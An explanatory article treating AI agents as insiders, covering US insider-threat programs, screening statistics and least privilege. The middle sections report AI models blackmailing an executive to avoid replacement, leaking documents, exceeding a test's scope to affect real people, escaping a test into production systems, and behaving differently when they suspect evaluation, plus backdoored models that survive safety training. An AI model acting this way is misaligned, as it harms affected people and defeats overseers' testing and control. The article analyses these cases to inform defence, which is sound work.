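# Insider-threat practice applied to AI agents with privileged access

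## What insider-threat programs do and why AI agents are now counted as insiders

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or information will use that access to do harm. Most computer security is meant to keep outsiders out, so it offers little protection against insiders, who already have access and usually need it for their jobs. Organisations concerned about this run insider-threat programs, which combine staff, rules and tools to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders. These programs were first developed for human employees. Companies now give similar access to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, running commands or using accounts, and many security teams have begun to count them as insiders.

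### Who is an insider

Definitions of an insider differ on whether the person must betray trust, and the difference matters for agents. The US government's 2012 policy, which appears in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", and the threat as the risk that an insider will do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reserves the word for a person who betrays trust. By that definition, someone who does harm by honest mistake would seem not to be an insider.

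The broad usage fits agents better, because much of the trouble they cause involves no betrayal. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that the US definition never required malice, so an AI model can be treated as an insider risk without first settling what it intends. The one obstacle is the word "person", but official terminology is somewhat flexible. The glossary in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) already counts a system process acting for an individual as a "user". Under a definition extended to machines, an insider is a person or AI agent with authorised access to an organisation's important systems or data.

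A malicious insider does harm deliberately. A typical human example is an engineer who accepts a job with a competitor and emails the design files to a private address before leaving. An agent counts as malicious if it acts against limits its instructions make plain, whether or not software can have motives. Clear examples are scarce. The closest may be a July 2026 incident, reported in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026), in which AI agents broke out of a controlled test and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even this is an imperfect example, because the agents had no authorised access at Hugging Face and were insiders only to whoever ran the test.

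A careless insider causes harm without intending to. For example, a clerk might attach the wrong spreadsheet and send customers' records to a stranger, or an agent told to clear out old test data might delete live records. Such mistakes by agents are apparently common. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, most of the incidents that Google DeepMind's monitoring had flagged came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively.

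With a compromised insider, the harm comes from an outsider who has taken over the insider's access. If an employee types a password into a fake login page, for example, the thief's later activity looks like the employee's. In 2025, attackers similarly took over the access of Drift's AI chat tool by stealing the tokens (digital passes that let one service act inside another) that customers had granted it. They used the tokens to pull Salesforce data belonging to hundreds of companies (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*). An outsider can also manipulate an agent without stealing its tokens, by planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket.

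The countermeasures that might work depend on the kind of insider. Fear of dismissal may restrain a departing engineer, but it won't keep an employee from being fooled by a fake login page.

### How the American programs arose

In the summer of 2010, WikiLeaks published a very large number of classified US documents. An interagency committee spent the following year reviewing how the government handled such material, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* of October 2011. On 7 October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that operated or used classified computer networks to name a responsible senior official, set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it one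 year to write binding minimum standards for the executive branch. The White House issued the standards and the National Insider Threat Policy on 21 November 2012, about six weeks after the deadline.

These rules remain in force. In May 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors, reminded companies with clearances that they too must run insider-threat programs. Its *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) traces the duty to the 2011 order and the 2012 policy. The rules place no obligation on companies that do no classified work.

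There are 26 minimum standards, in six categories.

| Category | Number of standards | What an agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials | 7 | Name an accountable official, write a policy and a plan, involve lawyers and privacy officers, control the program's records |
| Program personnel | 5 | Train the program's own staff in security fundamentals, response procedures, the law on personal data, civil liberties and referral rules |
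| Employee training and awareness | 3 | Train cleared employees within 30 days and then yearly, verify that they completed it, run an internal site for reporting concerns |
| Access to information | 4 | Give the program regular access to security, network and personnel records, and to intelligence about adversaries |
| Monitoring user activity | 4 | Monitor activity on classified networks, protect the results, collect signed acknowledgements, display warning banners |
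| Integration, analysis and response | 3 | Combine the information centrally, follow set procedures for inquiries, document every case |

Most of the 26 standards are administrative. Only a few directly concern detection, and none sets a level of performance, so an agency could meet them all without any idea of how many harmful insiders it misses. The task force has assessed more than 97 departments and agencies against the standards, checking whether the parts of a program exist.

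### How a program works

User activity monitoring means recording what an identified user does on a computer or network. Under the directive for national security systems, an agency must be able to watch and log a person's actions at any time, on any device that can access government information. The National Insider Threat Task Force requires at least five functions: logging keystrokes, capturing the full content of applications such as email and chat, capturing the screen, tracking files as users handle them, and raising an alert when activity meets a trigger, which is a condition analysts have set in advance. Ordinary audit logging records that someone logged on, opened a file or changed a permission, but not what the person typed or saw.

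Insider-threat programs give privileged users additional scrutiny. A privileged account can change systems, permissions or other people's data. Most people who hold one work in the IT department, which also installs the monitoring software, so the task force advises programs to keep the details of their triggers from IT staff.

An alert means little by itself, so programs have a central team, usually called the hub, that combines records from several departments. Technical staff supply usernames, access levels, audit data and print logs. Security offices supply clearance files, building-access records, reports of foreign travel and contacts, and financial disclosures. Human resources adds performance reviews, disciplinary files, payroll data and notices of resignation.

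Suppose an alert shows that an analyst copied four hundred files to a removable drive at eleven at night. If personnel records show a transfer to a sister office on Monday, and the supervisor confirms that the files belong to the new post, the explanation is probably dull. A resignation letter and an unreported trip abroad would look rather different, and the hub would open an inquiry, which might end in a referral to the FBI. The same technical event supports both stories. (The hub need not be sophisticated: a small agency can satisfy the standard by having representatives of each office bring paper files to a meeting.)

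Insider-threat programs combine monitoring and analysis with rules that limit what any insider can do. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends 22 practices to organisations of all kinds. These include least privilege (an account holds only the permissions its work requires), separation of duties (no single party can complete a sensitive operation alone) and the behavioural baseline (a statistical description of normal activity against which analysts compare new activity).

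### What the Carnegie Mellon cases can support

The guide comes from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has studied insiders since 2001, beginning with a project for the US Secret Service. It is based on a collection of more than 3,000 incidents, which includes only publicly disclosed cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of civil or criminal liability.

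The collection is valuable as a description of what such insiders did. The stresses that researchers most often identified around the incidents were termination of employment (375 cases), resignation (245) and a change of position within the organisation (55). People who took data out most often used email (141 incidents), followed by removable media (90) and paper (80). Saboteurs more often modified critical data than deleted it. Finance and insurance firms make up 28% of the victims whose industry the researchers recorded, and public administration makes up 20%.

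The collected cases can't show on their own whether a control works, because they leave out the thefts it prevented and the organisations that suffered no incident, with or without it. If three quarters of the victims had failed to review access rights, for example, that would prove nothing without knowing how many unharmed organisations had also failed to review them. Similarly, the 375 terminations describe people who ended up in court, so an employer can't use them to estimate the odds that a particular dismissed employee will retaliate.

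Judging a detection method takes quantities of a different sort:

- the base rate, which is the share of all people, sessions or actions that are actually harmful;
- the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the method flags;
- the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags;
- precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful.

The Carnegie Mellon collection includes no harmless employees, so it can't be used to calculate the base rate, the false alarm rate or precision. It also lacks the insiders whom nobody caught, so a detection rate calculated from it would be too high. Gardner and colleagues describe their recommendations as evidence-based, which is true in the sense that they respond to real events. Measuring how much harm each recommendation prevents would require evidence from elsewhere.

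### An agent with standing access

A software company might have a coding agent. Developers assign it tickets, which are short descriptions of a fault or a wanted feature, and the agent reads the source code, edits it, runs the tests and submits the result. The agent holds a repository key, which lets it read and change the company's code, and the password to the production database, the live database that contains customers' records. A developer gave it the password so that it could find out why certain invoices were wrong.

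Neither credential expires when a ticket closes, so the agent has standing access, meaning permission that stays in force between tasks without a new request each time. Under just-in-time access, the company would instead grant the database password for the invoice problem and withdraw it when that work ended. The agent's account is also privileged, because the password lets it change customer records as well as read them. The company keeps an action log, a record of the agent's tool calls, inputs, outputs and approvals.

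This company created a powerful insider unintentionally, because it needed a bug fixed. With the key alone, a harmful code change would still have to pass any tests and reviews before reaching customers, but the database password bypasses those checks.

Arrangements like this imaginary company's are common. Nearly three quarters of organisations let agents modify code, the configuration of their deployment pipelines or production systems, according to a Palo Alto Networks report that Pogorelec (2026) summarises in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*. Markovic uses data from customers of the security company Nudge Security to describe where agents' access comes from. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent works through the credentials of the employee who built it and can reach whatever that employee can reach. The permissions that connect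 AI tools to company data last until someone revokes them, frequently long after the employee has stopped using the tool, and an agent may keep its access when its creator moves to another job. Both companies sell security products and have an interest in the problem looking large, but governments have noticed the same trend. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts issued joint guidance on adopting agents, which notes that organisations increasingly build them into mission-critical environments.

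### Who has adopted the comparison

*I'm Sorry Dave* (April 2025), a paper on applying personnel security to "AI insiders", criticized the lack of meaningful exchange between people working on AI and people who manage human insiders. Fourteen months later, in June 2026, Google DeepMind published a security plan that treats its own AI agents as potential rogue insiders (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself*).

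The broadest evidence of adoption is a survey that Trellix published in October 2026. Trellix sells security products, which is a reason to treat its figures with caution. It surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees across the Americas, Europe, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, and 78% said their definition of insider risk includes AI agents and machine identities. Machine identities include older kinds of automated account, so the share who had agents specifically in mind could be lower.

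In the same survey, the 587 companies that reported an insider incident attributed an average of 43% of their incidents to careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by those people, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. These are averages of each company's own percentages, so a firm with two incidents counts as much as a firm with two hundred. The categories also separate human incidents by whether they were deliberate, but group all AI incidents together, whether an agent misread an instruction or an attacker had stolen its token.

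In the survey, 95% of companies linked an agent or other autonomous system to at least one insider incident in the past year. Pogorelec points out that this figure counts any link at all and doesn't show how many incidents were serious. Since 587 of the 600 companies reported an incident of some kind, "incident" probably covers many minor mishaps. The survey is fairly good evidence that security chiefs have changed how they talk about insiders before changing what they do, because 52% of them still have no insider-risk strategy in operation.

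### Where agents differ from employees

Calling an AI agent an insider encourages a company to apply the methods it already uses on staff, but those methods depend on facts about people, several of which are not true of agents.

The software company could start fifty instances of its coding agent at once, all running the same model with the same credentials. These instances may have exactly the same blind spots, which two employees seldom do, so an input that misleads one instance may mislead the rest. Keeping count of agents is also a problem. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) covers a report warning that non-human identities are multiplying beyond what existing systems can track.

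AI agents are also fast. Companies in the Trellix survey reported needing roughly seven hours to notice an insider incident, and eight more to act on it. At one database query per second, the coding agent could run about 25,000 queries before anyone noticed.

The coding agent can leave a nearly complete record of its activity, because almost everything it does to the company's systems passes through a tool call that the company can store. No log captures an employee's corridor conversations, reading at home or memories. But in the Palo Alto Networks findings, 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and 53% of engineers logged agent actions under their own identities or personal access tokens, which makes it hard for an investigator to tell whether the engineer or the agent took an action.

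Much of what a hub collects about employees is information such as foreign travel, debts, outside employment, or a grievance over a missed promotion. None of this exists for the coding agent, so the hub has only technical records and whatever it knows about the model's supplier and the employee who set the agent up.

The coding agent's behaviour can change with a model update. People change too, but usually over months and within limits that colleagues can see. A supplier can replace the model behind the agent overnight while the account name, key and password stay the same, so last week's description of normal activity may describe a model that is no longer in use. Even without updates, companies have difficulty saying what is normal for an agent, according to a report covered in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026).

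Finally, an agent has no career at stake. Termination and resignation top the list of stresses in the Carnegie Mellon cases, and neither has an obvious counterpart for the coding agent. Punishment has no obvious counterpart either. Cleared government employees sign a statement that monitoring records could be used against them, and banners on their networks warn of criminal or administrative action. A company could show the coding agent the same warning, and the text might change what the agent does, as any text in its input might, but the agent has no salary, clearance or liberty to lose.

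## Screening before access and watching for warning signs

An employer's earliest chance to stop an insider is before granting access, when it can reject applicants who seem likely to abuse the job. It can also keep checking the people it hires. Both measures work only if harmful insiders differ from harmless ones in ways an investigator can detect in time.

### From background checks to continuous vetting

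The US government's vetting system is unusually well documented. An applicant for a sensitive post fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers against records, and an adjudicator decides whether to trust the applicant. Between April and June 2026, the investigation alone took an average of 82 days for high-risk positions and 57 for moderate-risk ones, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which answers to the President for vetting reform. In *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the council estimates that about 80% of workers start work on a preliminary determination, which needs only clean forms, fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks. Much of the screening therefore happens after they start.

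A background check also becomes outdated. Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* explains that the government used to reinvestigate people with a secret clearance every ten years and those with a top secret clearance every five. Someone with a top secret clearance whose finances collapsed in the second year could go unexamined until the fifth.

Continuous vetting is meant to close that gap. Automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases, along with public records, at any time while the person holds a clearance. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, when a check finds a match, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather facts, and adjudicators either work with the person to fix the problem or suspend or revoke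 the clearance. The government's personnel office justifies continuous vetting in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* on the grounds that agencies learn of a risk in near real time instead of once every five years.

At the end of June 2026 the agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Defence contractors' staff now update their questionnaires every five years instead (Smith, 2026, *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*). By then the government had enrolled only 78% of the people it intends to cover in continuous vetting, and the council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor". Cases in which an alert needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

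The published figures don't show whether screening and monitoring catch harmful insiders. They are counts of days, enrolments and alerts, and even the counts of days are doubtful. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found serious faults in the timeliness data. The council's own summary, in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for the last months of 2025, is that 86% of agencies' timeliness data were inaccurate. The closest measure of quality is a count of alerts that gave the agency new information. But new information, such as a bankruptcy, doesn't necessarily show that someone is a threat, since most people who go bankrupt do not sell secrets.

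### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which Shaw and Sellers published in the CIA's journal in 2015, is the most influential account of which facts an investigator should care about. They reviewed cases of espionage, sabotage and violence by insiders and found that the same four elements kept appearing, in roughly the same order.

The first element is personal predispositions: a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgement, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or risky contacts and travel. The second element is stress, whether personal, professional or financial. Thomas Dolce, an Army employee convicted of espionage, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer. Under stress, a predisposed person begins to show concerning behaviour, such as truancy, quarrels with colleagues,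 security violations or unreported travel. The last element is a poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour or react so harshly that it makes matters worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and said afterwards that his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

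In Shaw and Sellers' model, risk grows as factors accumulate, but a sensible intervention or a change in circumstances can take a person off the path at any point. Much of the model's appeal to practitioners is that it gives managers an option other than calling security.

The figures supporting screening and watching for warning signs look strong. Of 24 convicted American spies in a 2010 study, 20 had problems with alcohol. In research that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78% of insiders had at least one setback at work, such as a poor performance review, before first contacting a foreign government, and 92% had one before handing over information. Among insiders who attacked their organisations' computer systems, 80% had already drawn attention through concerning behaviour. In 31% of attacks on financial firms' systems, someone else knew something specific about the plan.

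These percentages, like the Carnegie Mellon collection, cover only people who did harm, nearly all of whom were caught. Most loyal employees in a large organisation could easily have had a bad event at work over a few years too, since the category includes a "stressful work environment" and interpersonal problems. Shaw and Sellers concede that only a small minority of people with the predisposing traits go on to do harm, but they provide no matched group of employees who showed the same signs and did no harm.

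Without a comparison group, almost any biography can look in hindsight like a path to the crime. Shaw and Sellers discuss Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, and count among the signs her summers with family in Puerto Rico, a college year in Madrid, and her departure from an urgent meeting at the Pentagon. The year in Madrid may have mattered, because Cuban intelligence may have recruited her there, but many Americans have studied abroad and left a meeting early. The sequence is suspect for a similar reason. Stress precedes nearly every event, so researchers who work backwards from a crime will find it whether or not it contributed.

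The model may well still describe what led many insiders to act. Predicting who will act is harder, and some arithmetic shows by how much.

### Why most alarms are false

Let π be the base rate, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, and suppose an employer screens N people. Of these, πN are harmful, and the screen flags sπN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are harmless, and the screen flags f(1 − π)N of those as well. Precision is the harmful share of everyone flagged:

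precision = sπN / (sπN + f(1 − π)N) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

N cancels, so the size of the workforce doesn't affect the result. The base rate, π, has a large effect because when it is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too.

The standard illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence on using lie detectors to screen staff at the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test is somewhat better than any polygraph is likely to be. An examiner can set the threshold for failing low, to catch most spies, or high, to spare most loyal employees.

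| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Detection rate s | 80% | 20% |
| False alarm rate f | 16.0% | 0.39% |
| Precision | 8 / 1,606 = 0.5% | 2 / 41 = 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With π = 0.001, the formula gives the same precision as the counts. At the first setting, precision is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5%, so screening flags 200 loyal employees for every spy it flags. The second setting is ten times more precise but misses eight out of ten spies. Passing at that setting lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245.

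At that second setting the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which sounds excellent. An examiner who threw the machine away and passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time. (Readers of security vendors' brochures may want to keep this in mind when they meet the word "accuracy".)

To catch eight spies and have at least half of its alarms be genuine, the test could flag no more than about eight of the 9,990 loyal employees, a false alarm rate of 0.08%. The polygraph would flag far more. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate its accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about a definite act. Screening relies on vague questions about a whole career, so its accuracy is almost certainly lower. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the laboratories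 to rely on for employee screening, though it said that people's belief in the machine might deter some misconduct and prompt some admissions.

The same formula applies to the critical path. If 20 of 24 spies had trouble with alcohol, then s is 83%. Suppose that 10% of loyal employees also have such trouble, an invented but plausible figure. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the precision of alcohol trouble as a warning sign is 0.8%. The result could be worse for a poor review or a quarrel with colleagues. If harmless employees have bad events at work as often as harmful ones, then s equals f, precision equals the base rate π, and the sign carries no information, even if 92% of spies showed it.

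The critical-path model is not meant to be used to act on a single sign, and combining evidence does help. Suppose investigators take the 1,606 people who failed the more sensitive polygraph and apply a second check that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags only 1% of loyal staff. On average, they would end with about 6 spies and 16 loyal employees, a precision of 29%. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which they would not if both reacted to anxiety. It also assumes that such a second check exists. Medicine often has a more accurate follow-up test for patients who screen positive, but the National Research Council found none for the polygraph, and no serious research on combining the polygraph with other screening techniques. It advised using a failed polygraph, if at all, only to start a detailed investigation and never as grounds for a personnel decision. Investigators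 should treat a high score on the critical path the same way.

### What screening means for a model

A company can screen an AI agent, which has no private life to investigate, by checking what the model is, how it behaves in tests, and whether the model in use is still the one that was tested.

Checking where a model came from is the closest equivalent to checking an applicant's identity. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) proposes a bill of materials for agents, listing the model and its version, the source of any data used to adapt it, the system prompt (the standing instructions the agent receives), the agent's initial memory, and its tools and their permissions. If the model's weights are public, a company can compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A company can't do this with a closed model, so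 the supplier would issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of the service, and the company would have to trust the supplier. Chu specifies this scheme but presents no working tool for it.

Provenance checks would catch a substituted file but not a flaw in the genuine one. Chu also notes research in which fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) for an innocent purpose weakened its safety training. A company that fine-tunes a reputable model on its own codebase therefore has a model that the supplier never tested.

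Behavioural testing has one great advantage over any check on a person, which is that the result applies to every copy of a model with the same weights, instructions, tools and memory, because those copies are the same system. A clean polygraph is evidence about only one applicant. The software company in the earlier example could place its coding agent in a simulated office, give it a ticket and a database password it does not need, and record whether it uses the password. It could then reset everything and repeat the test thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, without the agent remembering earlier runs as a job applicant would remember earlier interviews.

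Repeated testing can also put an upper bound on the rate of rare misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a thousand. At that rate, fifty instances each closing a hundred tickets a day could still produce five failures daily. The bound also holds only for work that resembles the tests.

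Screening may also be more precise for models, because a given fault need not be as rare among them as spies are among employees. If one model in five had the fault, a test no better than the sensitive polygraph setting (s = 80%, f = 16%) would have a precision of 56%, compared with 0.5% when screening for spies. A false alarm also does less harm, since it delays a software rollout rather than ruining someone's career. But unlike a missed spy, a missed fault is present in every copy of the model the company runs.

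The company should rerun its tests whenever an entry in the bill of materials changes, such as the model version, the system prompt or a tool. Agents that keep memories between tasks can drift without any such change. Simulations that Chu summarises suggest significant divergence after about a thousand interactions, though Chu treats that number only as an order of magnitude. These agents need something closer to continuous vetting, with fresh tests on copies that carry the memories accumulated at work.

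### Stress tests on a simulated company

The best-known attempt to test models as insiders is *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on sixteen models from several developers that Anthropic published in June 2025. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal and access to the company's messages. The researchers then put pressure on the model by revealing that the company was about to replace it, by having the company adopt a new direction that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, or by doing both. The messages also revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair.

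In the most widely reported version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a second scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Instructions forbidding such behavior reduced it but did not eliminate it.

The researchers deliberately contrived the situation, leaving the models few other ways to pursue their goals, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the same models did not blackmail anyone or leak anything, so those stressors caused the difference in behaviour. Critical-path research lacks this kind of evidence because no one can test how a human insider such as Aldrich Ames would have behaved without the stressors.

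These models are long out of date, and their rates are weak evidence of how their successors behave. More recent evidence comes from a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The difference between this rate and the earlier 96% is not evidence of progress, because the later test involved no threat of replacement and no fictional affair, and it measured a different kind of misconduct.

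### Agents that recognise a test

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation and found the same pattern, and the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it believed the situation was simulated.

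People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it detects a test. The 2025 experiment gave some support to this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. The researchers sorted these runs by what the model had written, so another difference between the runs might explain part of the gap. The two cases suggest that awareness can make a test result look too good or too bad.

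Models now often recognise that they might be under evaluation. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43%, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction.

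An agent that behaves well only in tests has to tell tests from ordinary work. How well it can do this depends on both the 96% detection rate and the false alarm rate, which is how often it suspects a test during real tasks. If the false alarm rate is also 96%, the agent's suspicion is useless for telling the two apart, but if it is 2%, suspicion is an excellent guide. False alarms do happen, as when Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones.

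Chu defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent with a flaw from training that passes safety evaluations, performs correctly under test conditions, and goes wrong only in deployment. Chu argues that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent, because an evaluation can observe only what the agent does while being tested, and by definition this agent does nothing wrong then. Detection must therefore rely on monitoring the agent at work.

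The middle step of this argument is valid, but only because the agent is defined as one that passes every test. The same reasoning would prove that no interview can detect an applicant who interviews perfectly. It doesn't follow that such agents exist or are common, or that a real agent that passed a hundred tests would pass the next hundred, because nobody could verify that an actual model passes every test. The conclusion also applies only to tests that watch behaviour. Chu elsewhere looks to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find dormant flaws.

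The last step in the argument, to monitoring, is weaker still. In Chu's definition, the agent behaves correctly under "monitored/test conditions", and an agent that behaves whenever it is monitored will evade monitoring at work for the same reason it passes tests. Chu accepts a version of this for dormant flaws, which leave nothing unusual to log until triggered, and bases the case for monitoring on agents that drift gradually.

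Only evidence can show how much this matters. Let q be the share of harmful models that behave well in every test, and let s′ be the rate at which tests detect the rest. The overall detection rate is then s = (1 − q)s′. Chu's definition guarantees that tests catch none of the first group, but it does not determine q. In research that Chu cites, researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave on a trigger, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that people can build such a model, so q need not be zero, but it leaves open whether ordinary training produces one. Tests also continue to catch models that misbehave openly, including some that identified the situation as a test.

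An evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by giving a model the same tasks with and without the features that make them look like a test, and measuring how much its behavior changes. If it changes a lot, the company should give less weight to earlier test results that showed no problems.

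## Least privilege: limiting what an insider can reach

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its work requires. Nobody has to judge who is dangerous, because insiders can't misuse access they don't have. This matters because screening lets some harmful insiders through, and monitoring usually detects harm only after it has begun. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the rule in 1975. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes another of their principles, that the default should be no access, so that people have to justify each permission rather than each refusal.

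### How an organisation applies the rule

An organisation begins by listing its assets, since it can't restrict access to assets it doesn't know it has. Gardner and colleagues make this the first of their 22 practices. Each asset needs an owner who can say what different people should be able to do with it. For example, some people might be able to read a payroll file, fewer might be able to edit it, and one or two administrators might be able to change its permissions.

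Setting permissions individually for five thousand employees would be impractical, so organisations usually attach them to roles. A new payroll clerk gets the payroll clerk's permissions on the first morning. Roles save work but are less precise than individual permissions. If one clerk in ten handles pensions, adding the pension files to the existing role is easier than creating another, but it gives the other nine access they don't need.

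Just-in-time access temporarily grants permissions that people need only occasionally. A database administrator's everyday account might be unable to alter the live database. To repair a table, the administrator files a request specifying the table, the reason and a duration, such as two hours. Once a manager or an automatic rule approves the request, the system issues a credential that expires automatically after that time. Someone who steals the administrator's password when no temporary credential is active gets only the everyday account. But just-in-time access doesn't limit harm during the two hours, and if the rule approves every request, a malicious administrator can get access by filing one.

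Permissions also accumulate. An employee who moves from payroll to purchasing will ask for purchasing access until it arrives, but has no reason to complain about still having payroll access. To catch this, organisations periodically have a manager or system owner review a list of who can do what and confirm or remove each permission. The reviewer's easiest choice is to confirm everything, because they will hear the next day if they remove a permission someone needs, but will probably never hear about a needless one they leave in place.

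When a person's role ends, the organisation should promptly remove the permissions that came with it, change any shared passwords the person knew, and revoke any keys they copied into scripts.

### Measuring excess privilege

An account's excess privilege is the set of permissions it holds but did not use over some period.

Suppose the software company with the coding agent has 40 code repositories and 50 tables in its production database. The agent's repository key lets it read and change every repository, and its database password lets it read, change and delete data in every table. Over 90 days it worked on a few repositories, and it read three tables to find out why the invoices were wrong.

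| Credential | Permissions granted | Permissions used in 90 days | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository key | 40 × 2 = 80 | 10 (read 6 repositories, changed 4) | 70 |
| Database password | 50 × 3 = 150 | 3 (read 3 tables) | 147 |
| Total | 230 | 13 | 217 |

About 94% of the agent's permissions are excess, and that figure doesn't account for how long the agent held them. If the invoice ticket took one day, the agent held 13,500 permission-days of database access (150 permissions for 90 days) and used 3. Limiting the password to reading the three tables would cut the total to 270 permission-days, and also withdrawing the password when the ticket closed would cut it to 3.

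The company shouldn't simply delete everything in the last column, because an unused permission may still be needed. Permission to restore a backup, for example, may go unused for years and then matter a great deal. An account may also use permissions it doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases. Under the excess privilege measure, those permissions would count as justified. Permission to delete the customer table would also have the same weight as permission to read a list of postcodes.

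A stricter measure of excess access counts the permissions an agent doesn't need, rather than those it doesn't use. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied nine connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. They compared the permissions each connector requested with the smallest set that would support its advertised features, and found that six requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The surplus let it modify and delete email, although it advertised only reading. Claude's Gmail connector requested no surplus permissions, but its Google Drive connector requested permissions covering 45 operations when it needed only 27.

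### Counting administrators at the NSA

The best public record of an organisation trying to apply least privilege to its staff concerns the US National Security Agency. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The agency responded with 40 reforms under the name Secure-the-Net, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34. Congress then required an outside check. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) covers seven reforms that the auditors considered higher-risk. The declassified version has its figures blacked out.

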